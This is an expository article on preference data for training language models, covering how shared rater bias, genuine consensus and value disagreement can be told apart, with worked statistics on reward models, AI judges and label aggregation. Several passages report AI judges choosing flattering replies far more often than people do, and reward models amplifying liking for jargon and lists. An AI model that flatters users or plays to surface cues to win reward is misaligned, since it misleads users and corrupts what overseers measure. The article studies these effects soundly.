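# Distinguishing shared rater bias from genuine consensus and legitimate value disagreement in preference data

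## What agreement and disagreement among raters can mean

Preference data record which of two or more AI responses a rater, either a person or an AI model, chose or scored higher. Companies that build language models use these data to train models and to decide which of two models is better. Both uses require choosing a target, which is what the ratings should measure. The target might be factual accuracy, helpfulness under a written rubric, or what a particular population wants.

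When raters agree, they may all be right or all be making the same error. Disagreement may arise because some raters were careless or because they want different things. Each case calls for a different response from the data's owner, who in general can't tell which one applies by looking only at the votes.

### How ratings enter a model

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual route from ratings to a finished model. A rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks one. From many such choices, developers train a reward model, which predicts how highly raters would rate a response. The standard version gives each response a score *s* and sets the probability that a rater picks A over B at

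1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B)).

If two responses have equal scores, a rater is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one. A response that leads by one point has about a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Further training then pushes the language model towards responses that score well. Each response gets the same score whoever is reading it, so if half the raters like short answers and half like long ones, the reward model can represent that only as a smaller gap between two scores.

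Human ratings are expensive, so developers often use a language model, known as an AI judge, to rate answers instead. One early and influential prompt for AI judges, which Lambert reprints, instructs the model to ignore the answers' length, their order and the names of the assistants, evidently to keep these from swaying the verdict.

The method works because most people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. But as Lambert points out, the chosen answer is often only better than the alternative, not correct.

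### Why raters lean on the same cues

A rater who has five minutes to judge a long computer program, or who is judging a medical answer outside their training, cannot verify that it is correct. They can still see how long it is, whether it has headings, and how technical and confident it sounds. *Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of annotator disagreement, cites an experiment in which untrained annotators distinguished machine-written from human-written text no better than chance. Raters who cannot verify an answer still have to enter a verdict, so they have to rely on the visible cues.

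Every rater sees the same cues, and those cues tend to be correlated. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) models the correlation between judges as a function of five quantities: the number of cues, the correlation among them, how far judges differentiate between cues, the weight they give each cue, and how reliable the judges are. The correlation among the cues is central. For example, if one rater looks only at length, another looks only at headings, and the longer answer always has the headings, the two vote identically. They do so without copying each other or using the same rule.

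The model concerns judges in general. Applying it to raters who cannot check their material is a small inference, because raters rely more on cues when they can verify less.

### Why raters agree

Suppose a prompt asks who was president of the United States in 2006, and one response names George W. Bush while the other names Barack Obama. Raters who know the answer will agree because they are judging which response is correct, so they would still agree if someone changed the layout or length of either response.

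In a prompt from Lambert's book, a user is panicking about a presentation the next day. One response bluntly tells the user to practise, sleep and stop overthinking. The other acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run. Neither is factually wrong. If every rater picks the warmer one, their agreement reflects a value they share. Agreement counts as genuine consensus whether it comes from tracking the target or from shared values.

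*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates shared bias with pairs of responses that differ mainly in one surface feature. In one pair, the plain response explains that exercise helps to maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight, while the other makes much the same point with the terms "hemodynamic homeostasis" and "adipocyte lipolysis". If raters are supposed to judge usefulness to an ordinary reader, a panel that picks the second response because it sounds expert has a shared bias.

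It is harder to say how often people are drawn this way. In 2,500 comparisons from a widely used training set, Bharadwaj and colleagues found that when only one response was in list form, annotators chose it 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The responses also differed in other ways, so these percentages show an association with the cue but do not establish that it misled anyone.

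Instructions can also produce agreement. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, retell the story of a university project that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers sought high agreement between coders and got it, but their scheme put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*. The coders agreed because they reliably followed the same rules, but few viewers would judge violence that way.

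### Why raters disagree

Some disagreement is noise, meaning variation that would not recur if the same rater judged the same item again. Suppose a user types "hello", and the two responses are "Hello! How can I help?" and "Hi there, what can I do for you?" A rater who has to choose one may choose the other tomorrow. Xu and Jurgens report research in which annotators gave inconsistent responses about 25% of the time across four language tasks, so we should expect some disagreement even among raters who share the same values.

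Raters can also disagree because an item is ambiguous. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a study of two datasets of human comparisons, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, includes the prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One response introduces itself as a server and describes its qualities, while the other shows a command line and waits for input. Both are sensible readings of the request, and a rater's vote depends on which one they had in mind.

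The ambiguity can instead lie in the rater's instructions. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a user has just received a diagnosis, and one response explains the condition while the other lists what to do this week. Two raters with identical values could prefer different responses because they interpret "helpful" differently. Asking them again would not reveal the problem, since each would give the same answer as before. Clearer instructions would fix it, whereas training a separate model for each rater would preserve the misunderstanding.

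Value disagreement is a stable difference that comes from what raters care about. Another prompt in the collections asks for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet. One response states that physical discipline is not acceptable, and the other gives some methods. Raters may understand the request and the instruction the same way and still disagree about how people should treat animals, or about whether an assistant should lecture its user.

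Finally, a bias may affect only some of the raters. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote questions containing an opinion, such as whether modern art is "just lazy" compared with classical technique, and paired a neutral reply with one that flatters the user's view. People chose the flattering reply about half the time, while AI judges chose it roughly 75–85% of the time. A panel of both people and AI judges would therefore often disagree. If the goal is to measure what people prefer, much of that disagreement would come from the AI judges' bias toward flattery, and it would be a mistake to record it as a second point of view.

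Zhang and colleagues attribute over 75% of the disagreements they examined to individual taste or underspecified prompts, and a smaller share to errors in the responses that some raters missed or minded less. This is good evidence against treating every dissenting vote as carelessness, but weaker evidence for the exact share of each cause. The researchers assigned causes by reading the pairs, and when three of them labelled the same examples, their agreement was moderate, at about 0.6 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

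### An error needs a target

High agreement between raters is not, on its own, a sign of shared bias, because votes can correlate strongly when nobody has made a mistake. For example, ten flawless raters judging a hundred factual questions would cast identical votes on every one.

Error correlation, unlike agreement, measures the degree to which two raters are wrong on the same items. To compute it, an analyst marks each vote as right or wrong against a chosen reference and correlates the marks. The same votes can therefore give different results under different references. Suppose two raters who like brevity judge a hundred pairs and always pick the shorter answer, which is the more accurate one in 70 pairs. If the reference is what these raters want, they have made no errors, and the correlation is undefined. If the reference is accuracy, both are wrong on the same 30 pairs, and their error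 correlation is 1.

Error counts in published work also depend on the choice of reference. Kohli (2026) estimates in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* that nine AI judges carried about as much information as two independent ones. The judges' main task was to say whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli counted an answer as an error if it differed from the majority of 100 human annotators. Kohli acknowledges that where the annotators were divided, the majority label may be a plurality preference and not a correct answer. A judge marked wrong on such an item may only have agreed with the minority.

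The choice of target matters most for length. Bharadwaj and colleagues count a preference for long answers as a bias. Zhang and colleagues class disagreement over length as a matter of taste, and found it in 38% of the split pairs they examined in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers rewrote the weaker output in 300 comparisons to reverse which output was longer, then had annotators return to judge them. The researchers estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the margin above chance by which people had preferred the better output. They decline to call this a bias, because a better answer may need more words. All of these positions are defensible, since they rest on different ideas of what the ratings are for.

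### The effective number of raters

Once there is a target, a standard formula from survey statistics gives the cost of shared errors. Score each rater's error on an item as 1 if wrong and 0 if right. Suppose every rater's error has the same variance *v*, and every pair of raters has the same error correlation *r*. The average error of *n* raters then has variance

(v / n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

A panel of *m* fully independent raters would have variance v / m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of independent raters:

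n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

In practice, correlations differ from pair to pair, and *r* is their average. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured r = 0.21 in a panel of ten AI judges. At r = 0.2, ten raters are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2), or about 3.6, independent ones. Twenty are worth about 4.2, and a hundred about 4.8. Adding more raters with the same correlation brings the figure closer to 1 / r, which here is 5, but never above it.

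The formula measures lost precision, not the size or direction of a bias. Suppose ten raters score answers from 1 to 7, and each adds half a point to every answer, plus some independent random error. Correlation depends only on how errors vary around their average, so the constant half point has no effect on it. The value of *r* is zero and the formula gives ten independent raters, yet their average is still half a point too high. A bias that affects only some items, such as a liking for jargon, will usually raise *r*, but a dislike of jargon could produce the same value. Hossain and colleagues add that the effective number of raters does not predict how often a majority vote will be right.

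### Two opposite mistakes

Training on preference data can build a shared rater error into a model. If raters pick jargon because it sounds expert, the reward model learns to score jargon highly, and the language model learns to write it. The reward model can also amplify the error. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five surface features using controlled pairs that more or less isolated each one. On average, people mildly disliked the features (a correlation of −0.12 with their choices), while a reward model trained on preference data tended to favor them (+0.36).

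Hossain and colleagues show that errors shared by several AI judges can survive a filter that keeps only examples with strong consensus. When they trained small language models on data filtered this way, the average margin by which the models favored the better response over the worse one shrank once 20% or more of the data was contaminated. The share of pairs the models ranked correctly did not change by more than the measurement uncertainty, so the harm at that scale was limited.

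The opposite mistake is to discard a real value as if it were an error. One prompt in MultiPref asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response lists considerations in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some raters prefer the list and others the short reply. A majority vote keeps only one of these preferences, and Xu and Jurgens warn that such aggregation can hide minority perspectives. Sometimes the whole item is dropped, as in the original release of HelpSteer2, which left out samples with high disagreement. Keeping every vote does not fully solve the problem. Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models, even when trained on all the individual votes, favoured one response about as decisively on divided pairs as on agreed ones.

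Keeping only the pairs on which raters agree can lead to both mistakes at once. It would keep the jargon pair, which the whole panel got wrong, and drop the necklace pair, on which raters disagreed without anyone being wrong.

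## Why ratings alone cannot separate bias from values

To avoid both mistakes, the owner of the data needs to know what the raters were responding to when they voted. A small example shows why neither a larger panel nor a cleverer analysis of the votes can reveal this.

### Three panels with identical votes

Five raters compare pairs of responses, A and B. In each pair a hidden signal points to one of the two, and it points to A half the time. Each rater independently votes with the signal 90% of the time. The majority follows the signal whenever at least three raters do, which has probability

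0.9^5 + 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2 ≈ 0.991.

How often the majority is right depends on what the signal is:

- On a quality panel, the signal points to the more accurate response, and the target is accuracy. The majority is right 99.1% of the time.
- On a length panel, the target is still accuracy, but the signal points to the longer response, and length has nothing to do with accuracy. The majority picks the longer response 99.1% of the time and is right 50% of the time.
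- On a taste panel, the signal points to the warmer response, because all five raters value warmth. If the target is whatever most of the panel prefers, the majority is right by definition.

The expected distribution of votes is the same in all three cases. In 1,000 pairs, each panel would produce about 590 unanimous votes, 329 splits of four to one and 81 splits of three to two. Any two raters would agree on 82% of the pairs. These figures depend only on the 90% and the even split between A and B, not on what the signal means. Any given pattern of votes therefore has the same probability on all three panels, so no statistic computed from the votes could be used to tell them apart.

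Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. The majority's accuracy is not identifiable from votes. With a million pairs, we could estimate the 90% figure very precisely, but the votes would not show whether the majority is right 99.1% of the time or 50%.

An analyst who assumes the labels came from a quality panel would take a unanimous vote for A as odds of 9^5, or 59,049 to 1, that A is the more accurate response. If they came from the length panel, the odds are even. The effective number of raters also depends on which panel produced the labels. Measured against accuracy, the error correlation is 0 on the quality panel and 0.64 on the length panel, so the five raters are equivalent to five independent raters on the quality panel but only 1.4 on the length panel.

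Reading the responses helps with part of this. An analyst who measured their lengths would find that the length panel chose the longer response 90% of the time. If the analyst also knew that length was unrelated to accuracy, they could rule out the quality panel. They still could not tell whether the raters mistook length for accuracy or simply liked long answers, because both kinds of rater can choose exactly the same responses.

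### Splitting behaviour into wants and mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that this difficulty is general. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what someone wants from what they do. They describe a person by two things. A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. A planner *p* is the procedure that turns those wants into actions, with all its biases and errors. Together they produce the person's policy π, meaning what the person does in every situation:

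p(R) = π.

An observer sees only the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann make the observer's task as easy as possible by assuming that the observer knows the policy perfectly. If the policy is a rater's, the observer would already know how the rater would vote on every possible pair, so collecting more votes would add nothing.

The theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy when given that reward function. The proof is that a planner can ignore the reward function and always output the observed policy. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

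Consider a rater who always picks the longer response. Most people would guess that this rater wants useful answers and mistakes length for usefulness. Armstrong and Mindermann construct three other kinds of split that fit any behaviour just as well. Applied to this rater, they are:

- The rater wants nothing, and picks the longer response out of fixed habit.
- The rater wants to pick the longer response, and does so flawlessly.
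- The rater wants to pick the shorter response, and is perfectly bad at getting what they want.

Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, does not rule out the absurd explanations above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of the thing. Applying a split's planner to its reward function yields the policy, and that takes only a short extra instruction, so no split can be much simpler than the policy itself. The three splits above each consist of the policy plus a few lines of code, so they are about as simple as a split can be.

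The sensible explanation has to include more information, such as how strong each bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they were willing to pay for goods. The effect seems to have been stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's biases would need many such details, and the policy does not determine them.

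Choosing the simplest explanation of behaviour cannot even separate a reward function from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward and have the planner reverse it back before acting, the behaviour stays the same and the description is only a few characters longer.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the results about the absurd splits and the reversed sign, given a programming language in which the basic operations are short. They conjecture, with supporting examples, that the sensible split is more complex. But the reversed-sign result is enough to rule out simplicity as a tiebreaker, even if the conjecture is false.

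Choosing a split therefore requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about the reward function or the planner that favour some splits over others and that nobody can deduce from observation. People regularly judge each other to be acting irrationally, and they often agree about it. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, they must share assumptions that they did not learn from behaviour alone. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give the example that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. They compare such assumptions to labelled examples in machine learning and conclude that learning human values must be at least "semi-supervised".

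In preference data, the claim that raters do not value padding for its own sake would be a normative assumption. It may well be true, but the votes cannot confirm it, so anyone who adopts it has to defend it on other grounds.

Evidence other than behaviour can narrow the possible explanations for a choice. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice calls Bob's bet with a hand that beats all but one of the hands he could hold. She may want his money and have worked out the odds, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and have taken his confidence as a sign that he holds the better hand. The call is consistent with both aims, though they are opposites. If Alice were a computer program, someone reading her code could check whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided the variables meant what their names suggested. Asking raters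 for their reasons is a similar but weaker check because, as Gorman and Armstrong point out, people often don't state what they really want.

### What has to be added to learn a bias

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) accepts the theorem and looks for modest assumptions that get around it. In one example, a student starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. People would infer that the student underestimated the work, not that the student wanted to lose sleep and be late. A method that treats every departure from good planning as a random slip cannot represent that mistake.

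Shah and colleagues first assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks. This is not enough, because a person who always pursues the opposite of what they want also plans consistently. Shah and colleagues therefore try two additional assumptions.

One approach is to include tasks where the observer already knows what the person wants. A neural network learns from these tasks how the person turns wants into actions. Researchers then hold the network fixed and search for the rewards that would make it reproduce the person's behaviour in the remaining tasks. The equivalent for ratings is a trusted set, a small group of items whose labels come from a source believed not to share the raters' bias. If raters often pick the longer response in trusted pairs where the shorter one is correct, an analyst can estimate how much length sways them and correct for it on other items. This works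 only if the trusted labels are right and the bias is the same on those other items. Raters who can check arithmetic but not medical advice might rely on length only for the medical advice, and a trusted set of arithmetic problems would then miss the bias.

The other addition is to assume that the person is close to rational. The observer knows none of the rewards. The network starts by imitating a perfect planner, and training then adjusts the network and the inferred rewards together. For ratings, this means assuming that most votes already follow the target. That assumption suits the quality panel, but on the length panel it would lead an analyst to conclude wrongly that the raters want length.

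The researchers tested both methods on simulated people who moved around a grid of 14 by 14 squares, seven of which carried rewards or penalties. Some of the simulated people were short-sighted, others were overconfident about where their moves would take them, and half of them also acted partly at random. The score was the share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by relying on the inferred rewards:

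| Assumption about the simulated people | Average share of reward |
|---|---|
| Perfectly rational | 67.0% |
| Rational apart from random slips | 79.7% |
| Close to rational, bias learned | 86.4% |
| Some rewards known, bias learned | 89.5% |
| None of these, everything learned together | 2.6% |

Learning the bias did better on average than assuming the wrong one, but the neural network's imprecise planning lowered performance. For a simulated person with no bias, the method with known rewards scored 86.9%, while an exact model of the planner scored 98.1%.

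The last row of the table is the most relevant to preference data. The version with no starting assumption recovered almost nothing about what the simulated people wanted, yet it predicted their actions better. In grids with the same rewards but new walls, it predicted 72.4% of the unbiased person's moves, against 63.6% for the version that started from near-rationality. A reward model that predicts new votes very well may likewise have learned little about what the raters value. However, these simulations used simple tasks, and Shah and colleagues note that real people may well have different biases in different tasks.

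### Agreement without accuracy

Raters could share a mistake without anyone being able to tell from their votes. Correlated cues can lead even raters with different habits into the same mistake, and Broomell and Budescu model how closely such raters can agree. Two of the model's five quantities, the number of cues and the correlation among them, describe the environment, and the other three describe the raters.

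In the model, each judge's opinion is a weighted average of the cues plus random error, with weights that add up to 1. For two judges who are equally noisy and weight the cues equally unevenly, their formula for the correlation can be rearranged as

[c + (1 − c)S] / {[c + (1 − c)T] × (1 + δ)}.

Here *c* is the correlation between any two cues. *S* is the sum, over all cues, of the product of the two judges' weights, and *T* is the sum of one judge's squared weights. *S* and *T* therefore reflect both the number of cues and the pattern of weights. δ is the variance of a judge's random error divided by the variance of their opinion without that error.

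Suppose there are four cues: length, headings, technical vocabulary and a confident tone. One judge gives them weights of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and another gives them the same weights in reverse order. Then *S* is 0.20 and *T* is 0.30. With δ at 1/9 and uncorrelated cues, the judges' opinions correlate at 0.60. If the cues correlate with each other at *c* = 0.5, the correlation between the judges rises to 0.83. The judges have opposite priorities but still agree closely, because a response that is strong on one cue tends to be strong on the others. As *c* approaches 1, the effect of the weights disappears and only random error makes the judges disagree.

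This formula for agreement does not include the truth. A judge's accuracy, meaning their correlation with the truth, equals the correlation between each cue and the truth divided by the standard deviation of the judge's opinions. That standard deviation is 0.85 in the example with correlated cues, so if each cue correlates with the truth at 0.5, each judge's accuracy is 0.59. If the cues are uncorrelated with the truth, the judges' accuracy is zero, but their agreement is still 0.83.

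Agreement between judges does not guarantee any minimum level of accuracy, although high accuracy does guarantee some agreement. Under Broomell and Budescu's bound, two equally noisy judges who each correlate with the truth at 0.9 must correlate with each other at 0.62 or more.

To test the model, Broomell and Budescu asked 16 fantasy baseball players to estimate the worth of professional players from statistics alone. Four groups saw different sets of statistics. The average correlation between judges ranged from 0.61 to 0.88 across the groups, and the model predicted each group's average to within 0.08 and ranked the groups correctly. The test was fairly easy because the researchers estimated the judges' weights from the same ratings whose correlation they were predicting. It also used numerical estimates, whereas preference data usually record a choice between two responses.

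### Keeping both explanations open

If votes cannot show whether a bias is at work, an analyst can still calculate how likely each explanation is. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, do this in a procedure for checking labels. A platform that holds a label for an item, such as "response A is better", may ask more raters whether the label is right. The researchers call each such request an inspection.

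The procedure tracks two hidden facts about the item together: whether the label is correct, and whether a shared bias is active. The bias, if active, stays active through every inspection of that item. The model allows for several biases, but one is enough to show how it works. An inspection supports the label with probability 1 / (1 + e^−x). The value of *x* is *w* if the label is correct and −*w* if it is wrong, where *w* measures how well raters detect the truth. An active bias in favour of the label adds *d*. With *w* = 1 and *d* = 2, the possibilities are:

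| Label | Shared bias | x | Chance that an inspection supports the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Inactive | 1 | 73% |
| Correct | Active | 3 | 95% |
| Wrong | Inactive | −1 | 27% |
| Wrong | Active | 1 | 73% |

When *d* is exactly twice *w*, a correct label without bias and a wrong label with bias give the same result. Yang and colleagues call this the aliasing point. Repeating the inspection any number of times cannot separate the two explanations there.

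Suppose the label is wrong and the bias is active, but the analyst ignores bias and treats every inspection as independent evidence. With *w* = 1, each supporting verdict multiplies the odds that the label is correct by about 2.7, and each opposing verdict divides them by the same factor. If the analyst begins 70% confident and 15 of 20 inspections support the label, the odds rise from 7:3 to about 51,000:1. Yang and colleagues prove that such an analyst's confidence in the wrong label approaches certainty as inspections accumulate. This happens whenever *d* is greater than *w*, not only at the aliasing point.

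An analyst who tracks both facts behaves differently. Take a prior probability of 0.7 that the label is correct and 0.3 that the bias is active, and treat the two as independent at the start. The four possibilities then have these probabilities:

- correct label, no bias: 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49
- correct label, bias: 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21
- wrong label, no bias: 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21
- wrong label, bias: 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09

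As inspections accumulate, about 73% of them support the label. This gradually eliminates the two possibilities that predict 95% and 27%. The other two predict 73% equally well, so the ratio between them stays at 49 to 9. The probability that the label is correct therefore settles at

0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09) ≈ 0.84.

The analyst's confidence in the label rises from 0.70 and levels off at 0.84, however many inspections are made. This is much better than false certainty, but the analyst has still become more confident in a wrong label. The limit also depends entirely on the starting assumptions. If the prior probability of bias had been 0.5, the limit would have been 0.70, and with a prior of 0.7 it would have been 0.50. The analyst cannot tell from the inspections which of these priors was right.

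The two explanations are almost as hard to tell apart when *d* is only close to twice *w*, because near that aliasing point the information from each inspection is roughly proportional to the square of the distance from it. With *w* = 1 and *d* = 2.1, shifting the odds between the two explanations by a factor of ten would take more than 2,000 inspections on average.

Real AI judges can come close to this. Yang and colleagues examined recorded judgments on LLMBar, a set of response pairs that tests AI judges against human preferences. In its adversarial part, follow-up judgments supported the initial choice 68.8% of the time when it was correct and 68.5% of the time when it was wrong, so further agreement was almost no evidence that the choice was correct. On LLMJudge, a collection of relevance ratings, follow-up judgments supported correct labels about 17 percentage points more often than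 wrong ones, so repeated checking can sometimes help.

### When a new source breaks the tie

The platform can ask a different source for a new label instead of inspecting the existing one again. At the aliasing point, this helps only if the new source has a different ratio of *d* to *w*. A source that is twice as good at detecting the truth but also twice as susceptible to the bias does not break the tie, because its ratio is the same.

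In one of Yang and colleagues' worked examples, the new source has *w* = 1.2 and *d* = 0.8. It agrees with a correct, unbiased label 77% of the time and with a wrong label backed by bias only 40% of the time. If the analyst's belief has settled at 0.84, one disagreement from this source lowers it to about 0.68, and a second, independent one to about 0.45. The source still has to be accurate enough to be worth using. On LLMJudge, the replacement labels contained more errors overall than the labels they were meant to replace.

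Yang and colleagues tested the whole procedure on 40 claims from FEVER, a collection of factual statements with evidence from Wikipedia. They gave 32 claims a correct initial label and eight a wrong one. To create a shared bias, they wrote a possibly false background account for each claim and gave it to both the AI model that inspected labels and the one that produced new labels. A third model, the final arbiter, did not receive the account and searched for evidence itself. At each step, the procedure weighed the fee for more evidence against the risk of accepting a wrong label.

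One claim stated that *The Hobbit* was not published on September 21, 1937. The book was published that day, so the initial label, "refuted", was correct. The background account wrongly gave the date as September 22. The inspection and the new label both followed the account, and the procedure switched to the wrong label, which it estimated had a 76% chance of being right. It had also raised its estimate of the probability that the account was influencing the judgments, so it consulted the arbiter, which restored the correct label.

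Over all 40 claims, the results were:

| Procedure | Wrong final labels | Average fee (thousandths of a yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every initial label | 8 | 0 |
| Treat judgments as independent | 1 | 0.58 |
| Track correctness and bias jointly (JABER) | 0 | 0.88 |
| Track correctness and bias separately | 0 | 0.91 |
| Send every claim to the arbiter | 0 | 2.64 |

JABER and the method that assumes independence differed in accuracy by a single claim, which is too little to show that either is more accurate. JABER's saving is clearer, since it matched the arbiter's perfect record for about a third of the fee. Tracking the two facts jointly instead of separately saved a further 2.7%, but this advantage depended on the penalties for wrong and unresolved labels. Under one of the other penalty settings tested, the joint version's total costs were 19% higher than the separate version's.

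The procedure also relies on knowledge from outside the votes. Yang and colleagues estimated how strongly each model responds to truth and to bias from a trusted set of 16 other claims whose answers they knew. They also deliberately kept the background account from the arbiter, whereas a platform using real raters would have to find out which sources are free of the bias. Finally, the procedure assumes that every item has a true label. It can help distinguish a quality panel from a length panel, but it does not apply to a taste panel, where the raters' preference is itself the target.

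## What label-aggregation methods treat as the truth

A label-aggregation method combines several raters' votes on each item into one answer, often with an estimate of each rater's accuracy. Most of these methods do not use items with known correct answers. Votes alone do not show what the raters were responding to, so the method must rely on an assumption, usually that some pattern many raters share is the truth.

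A small case shows how much depends on this assumption. Ten raters compare responses A and B in 100 pairs. All ten agree on 60 pairs. On the other 40, the same seven raters pick one response and the same three pick the other. Any of these explanations would produce the same votes:

- The three are careless. They read only the opening line of each response, and in 40 pairs the opening lines are misleading.
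- The three are better informed. The 40 pairs concern drug interactions, the three are pharmacists, and the seven share a popular misconception.
- The three hold other values. The 40 pairs set a thorough response against a brief one, and the three prefer brevity.

A majority vote returns the seven raters' choice on all 40 pairs. It counts every rater equally, which makes sense if they are about equally reliable and make mistakes independently. If the goal is accuracy, the result is right when the other three raters are careless, but wrong on all 40 pairs when they are pharmacists. If the three simply prefer brevity, the result is what 70% of the panel wanted, but the output doesn't show that the other 30% wanted something else.

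### The Dawid–Skene algorithm

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) estimates how often individual observers make errors in patient records when nobody knows the patient's true response. Its method is now a common way to combine labels from crowd workers. The documentation for Stan, a statistical programming language, describes it as a noisy-measurement model that treats raters like diagnostic tests for a condition nobody observes directly.

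The model assumes that each item has one true label. It also assumes that, for a given true label, each rater's vote is independent of the others' votes. Statisticians call this conditional independence. Each rater has an error matrix, a table of how likely the rater is to give each answer for each true label. As Toloka, a crowdsourcing company, sets out in its software documentation, the algorithm alternates between estimating the labels and estimating these matrices:

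1. Start with a guess about each item, usually the share of votes for each label.
2. Treat the current guesses as the truth, and count how often each rater gives each answer for each true label. This fills in the error matrices. Count how common each label is as well.
3. Use the matrices to update the guesses. The probability of a label is proportional to how common it is, multiplied by the probability of every rater's vote if that label were true.
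4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the seven choose A half the time, both when the panel is unanimous and when it is split. The algorithm starts with 100% confidence in the shared answer on the 60 unanimous pairs and 70% confidence in the seven's answer on the 40 split pairs. Each of the seven is then credited with 60 + 40 × 0.7 = 88 correct answers, and each of the three with 60 + 40 × 0.3 = 72. With accuracies of 88% and 72%, the odds that the seven are right on a split pair become

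(0.88 / 0.12)^7 × (0.28 / 0.72)^3 ≈ 67,000 to 1.

When the algorithm recounts with these odds, it estimates that the seven raters are almost 100% accurate and the three are 60% accurate, and the estimates settle there. The 60% is how often the three agree with the seven, so it would be the same whether the three were careless readers, pharmacists or people who like brevity.

The algorithm can also settle on the opposite answer. If an analyst starts it with the three at 99% accuracy and the seven at 60%, it ends up accepting the three's answer on every split pair. But the solution that favours the seven fits the votes better by a factor of about 10^117, because it implies three mistakes on each split pair rather than seven. Assuming conditional independence means counting these as separate mistakes. If the seven are all repeating one misconception, they have in effect made only one mistake,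 and the better fit is no evidence that they are right.

Estimating raters' accuracy is useful when they err independently. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, simulated six independent judges of mixed quality. A majority vote was right 59.7% of the time, compared with 72.6% for a vote weighted by each judge's estimated accuracy. With six strong judges, the gain was negligible, from 99.5% to 99.7%.

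The weight given to a rater who is equally accurate on both labels is proportional to log(p / (1 − p)), where *p* is the rater's estimated accuracy. The weight is zero at 50% accuracy and negative below that. If the three had disagreed with the seven on 60 pairs instead of 40, the algorithm would have scored them at 40% and counted each of their votes as evidence for the other response. A minority whose values differ from the majority's on most items would push the labels away from the responses it prefers.

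A bias shared by the whole panel causes a different problem. On the length panel described earlier, the algorithm would score every member as about 90% accurate and label the longer response as correct. A newcomer who always picked the accurate response would match those labels half the time, so the algorithm would score them near 50% and give them almost no weight.

Among later models, GLAD also estimates how difficult each item is, and MACE estimates which raters answer without doing the task. Both still infer a single hidden answer per item and treat the votes as independent once that answer and these other quantities are known.

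### Cultural consensus theory

*Culture as Consensus* (Romney, Weller and Batchelder, 1986) presents a method for inferring what a culture believes from its members' answers to questions such as which illnesses call for a hot remedy. The method resembles Dawid–Skene mathematically, but the answer it recovers is correct for that culture by definition, whether or not the remedy works. An informant's "competence" is the share of the culture's answers that the informant knows.

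The method estimates competence from how often people agree. Suppose two people answer yes-or-no questions and guess whenever they do not know the culture's answer. If their competences are *d*₁ and *d*₂, they both know an answer with probability *d*₁*d*₂. Otherwise they match half the time, by luck. Their rate of matching is therefore

d₁d₂ + (1 − d₁d₂) / 2,

which means that d₁d₂ equals twice the matching rate minus 1. With three or more people, the matching rates of all the pairs are enough to work out each person's competence. The method then weights people's answers by competence to estimate the answer key, which is the culture's answer to every question.

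The theory applies only if there is one answer key. It also requires people to answer separately, and the questions to cover one topic at a similar level of difficulty. To test for a single key, the analyst puts the corrected matching rates for every pair of people in a table and looks for the patterns that best account for them. Each pattern has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the agreement it explains. If there is one key, the first eigenvalue should be much larger than the second, and everyone should be positively related to the first pattern. A common rule of thumb is a ratio of at least 3 to 1, though later work suggests that it should be well above that, perhaps 5 to 1.

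The panel of ten does poorly on this test. Two raters on the same side always match, so their corrected rate is 1. Two on opposite sides match on 60% of the pairs, which corrects to 0.2. If each rater's match with themselves also counts as 1, the eigenvalues are 7.2 and 2.8, a ratio of 2.6. The usual procedure estimates the self-matches from the one-key model instead, which raises the ratio to about 3.7. The result is borderline under the older rule and fails the stricter one. An analyst using Dawid–Skene would not see this problem without separately checking whether the method's assumptions fit.

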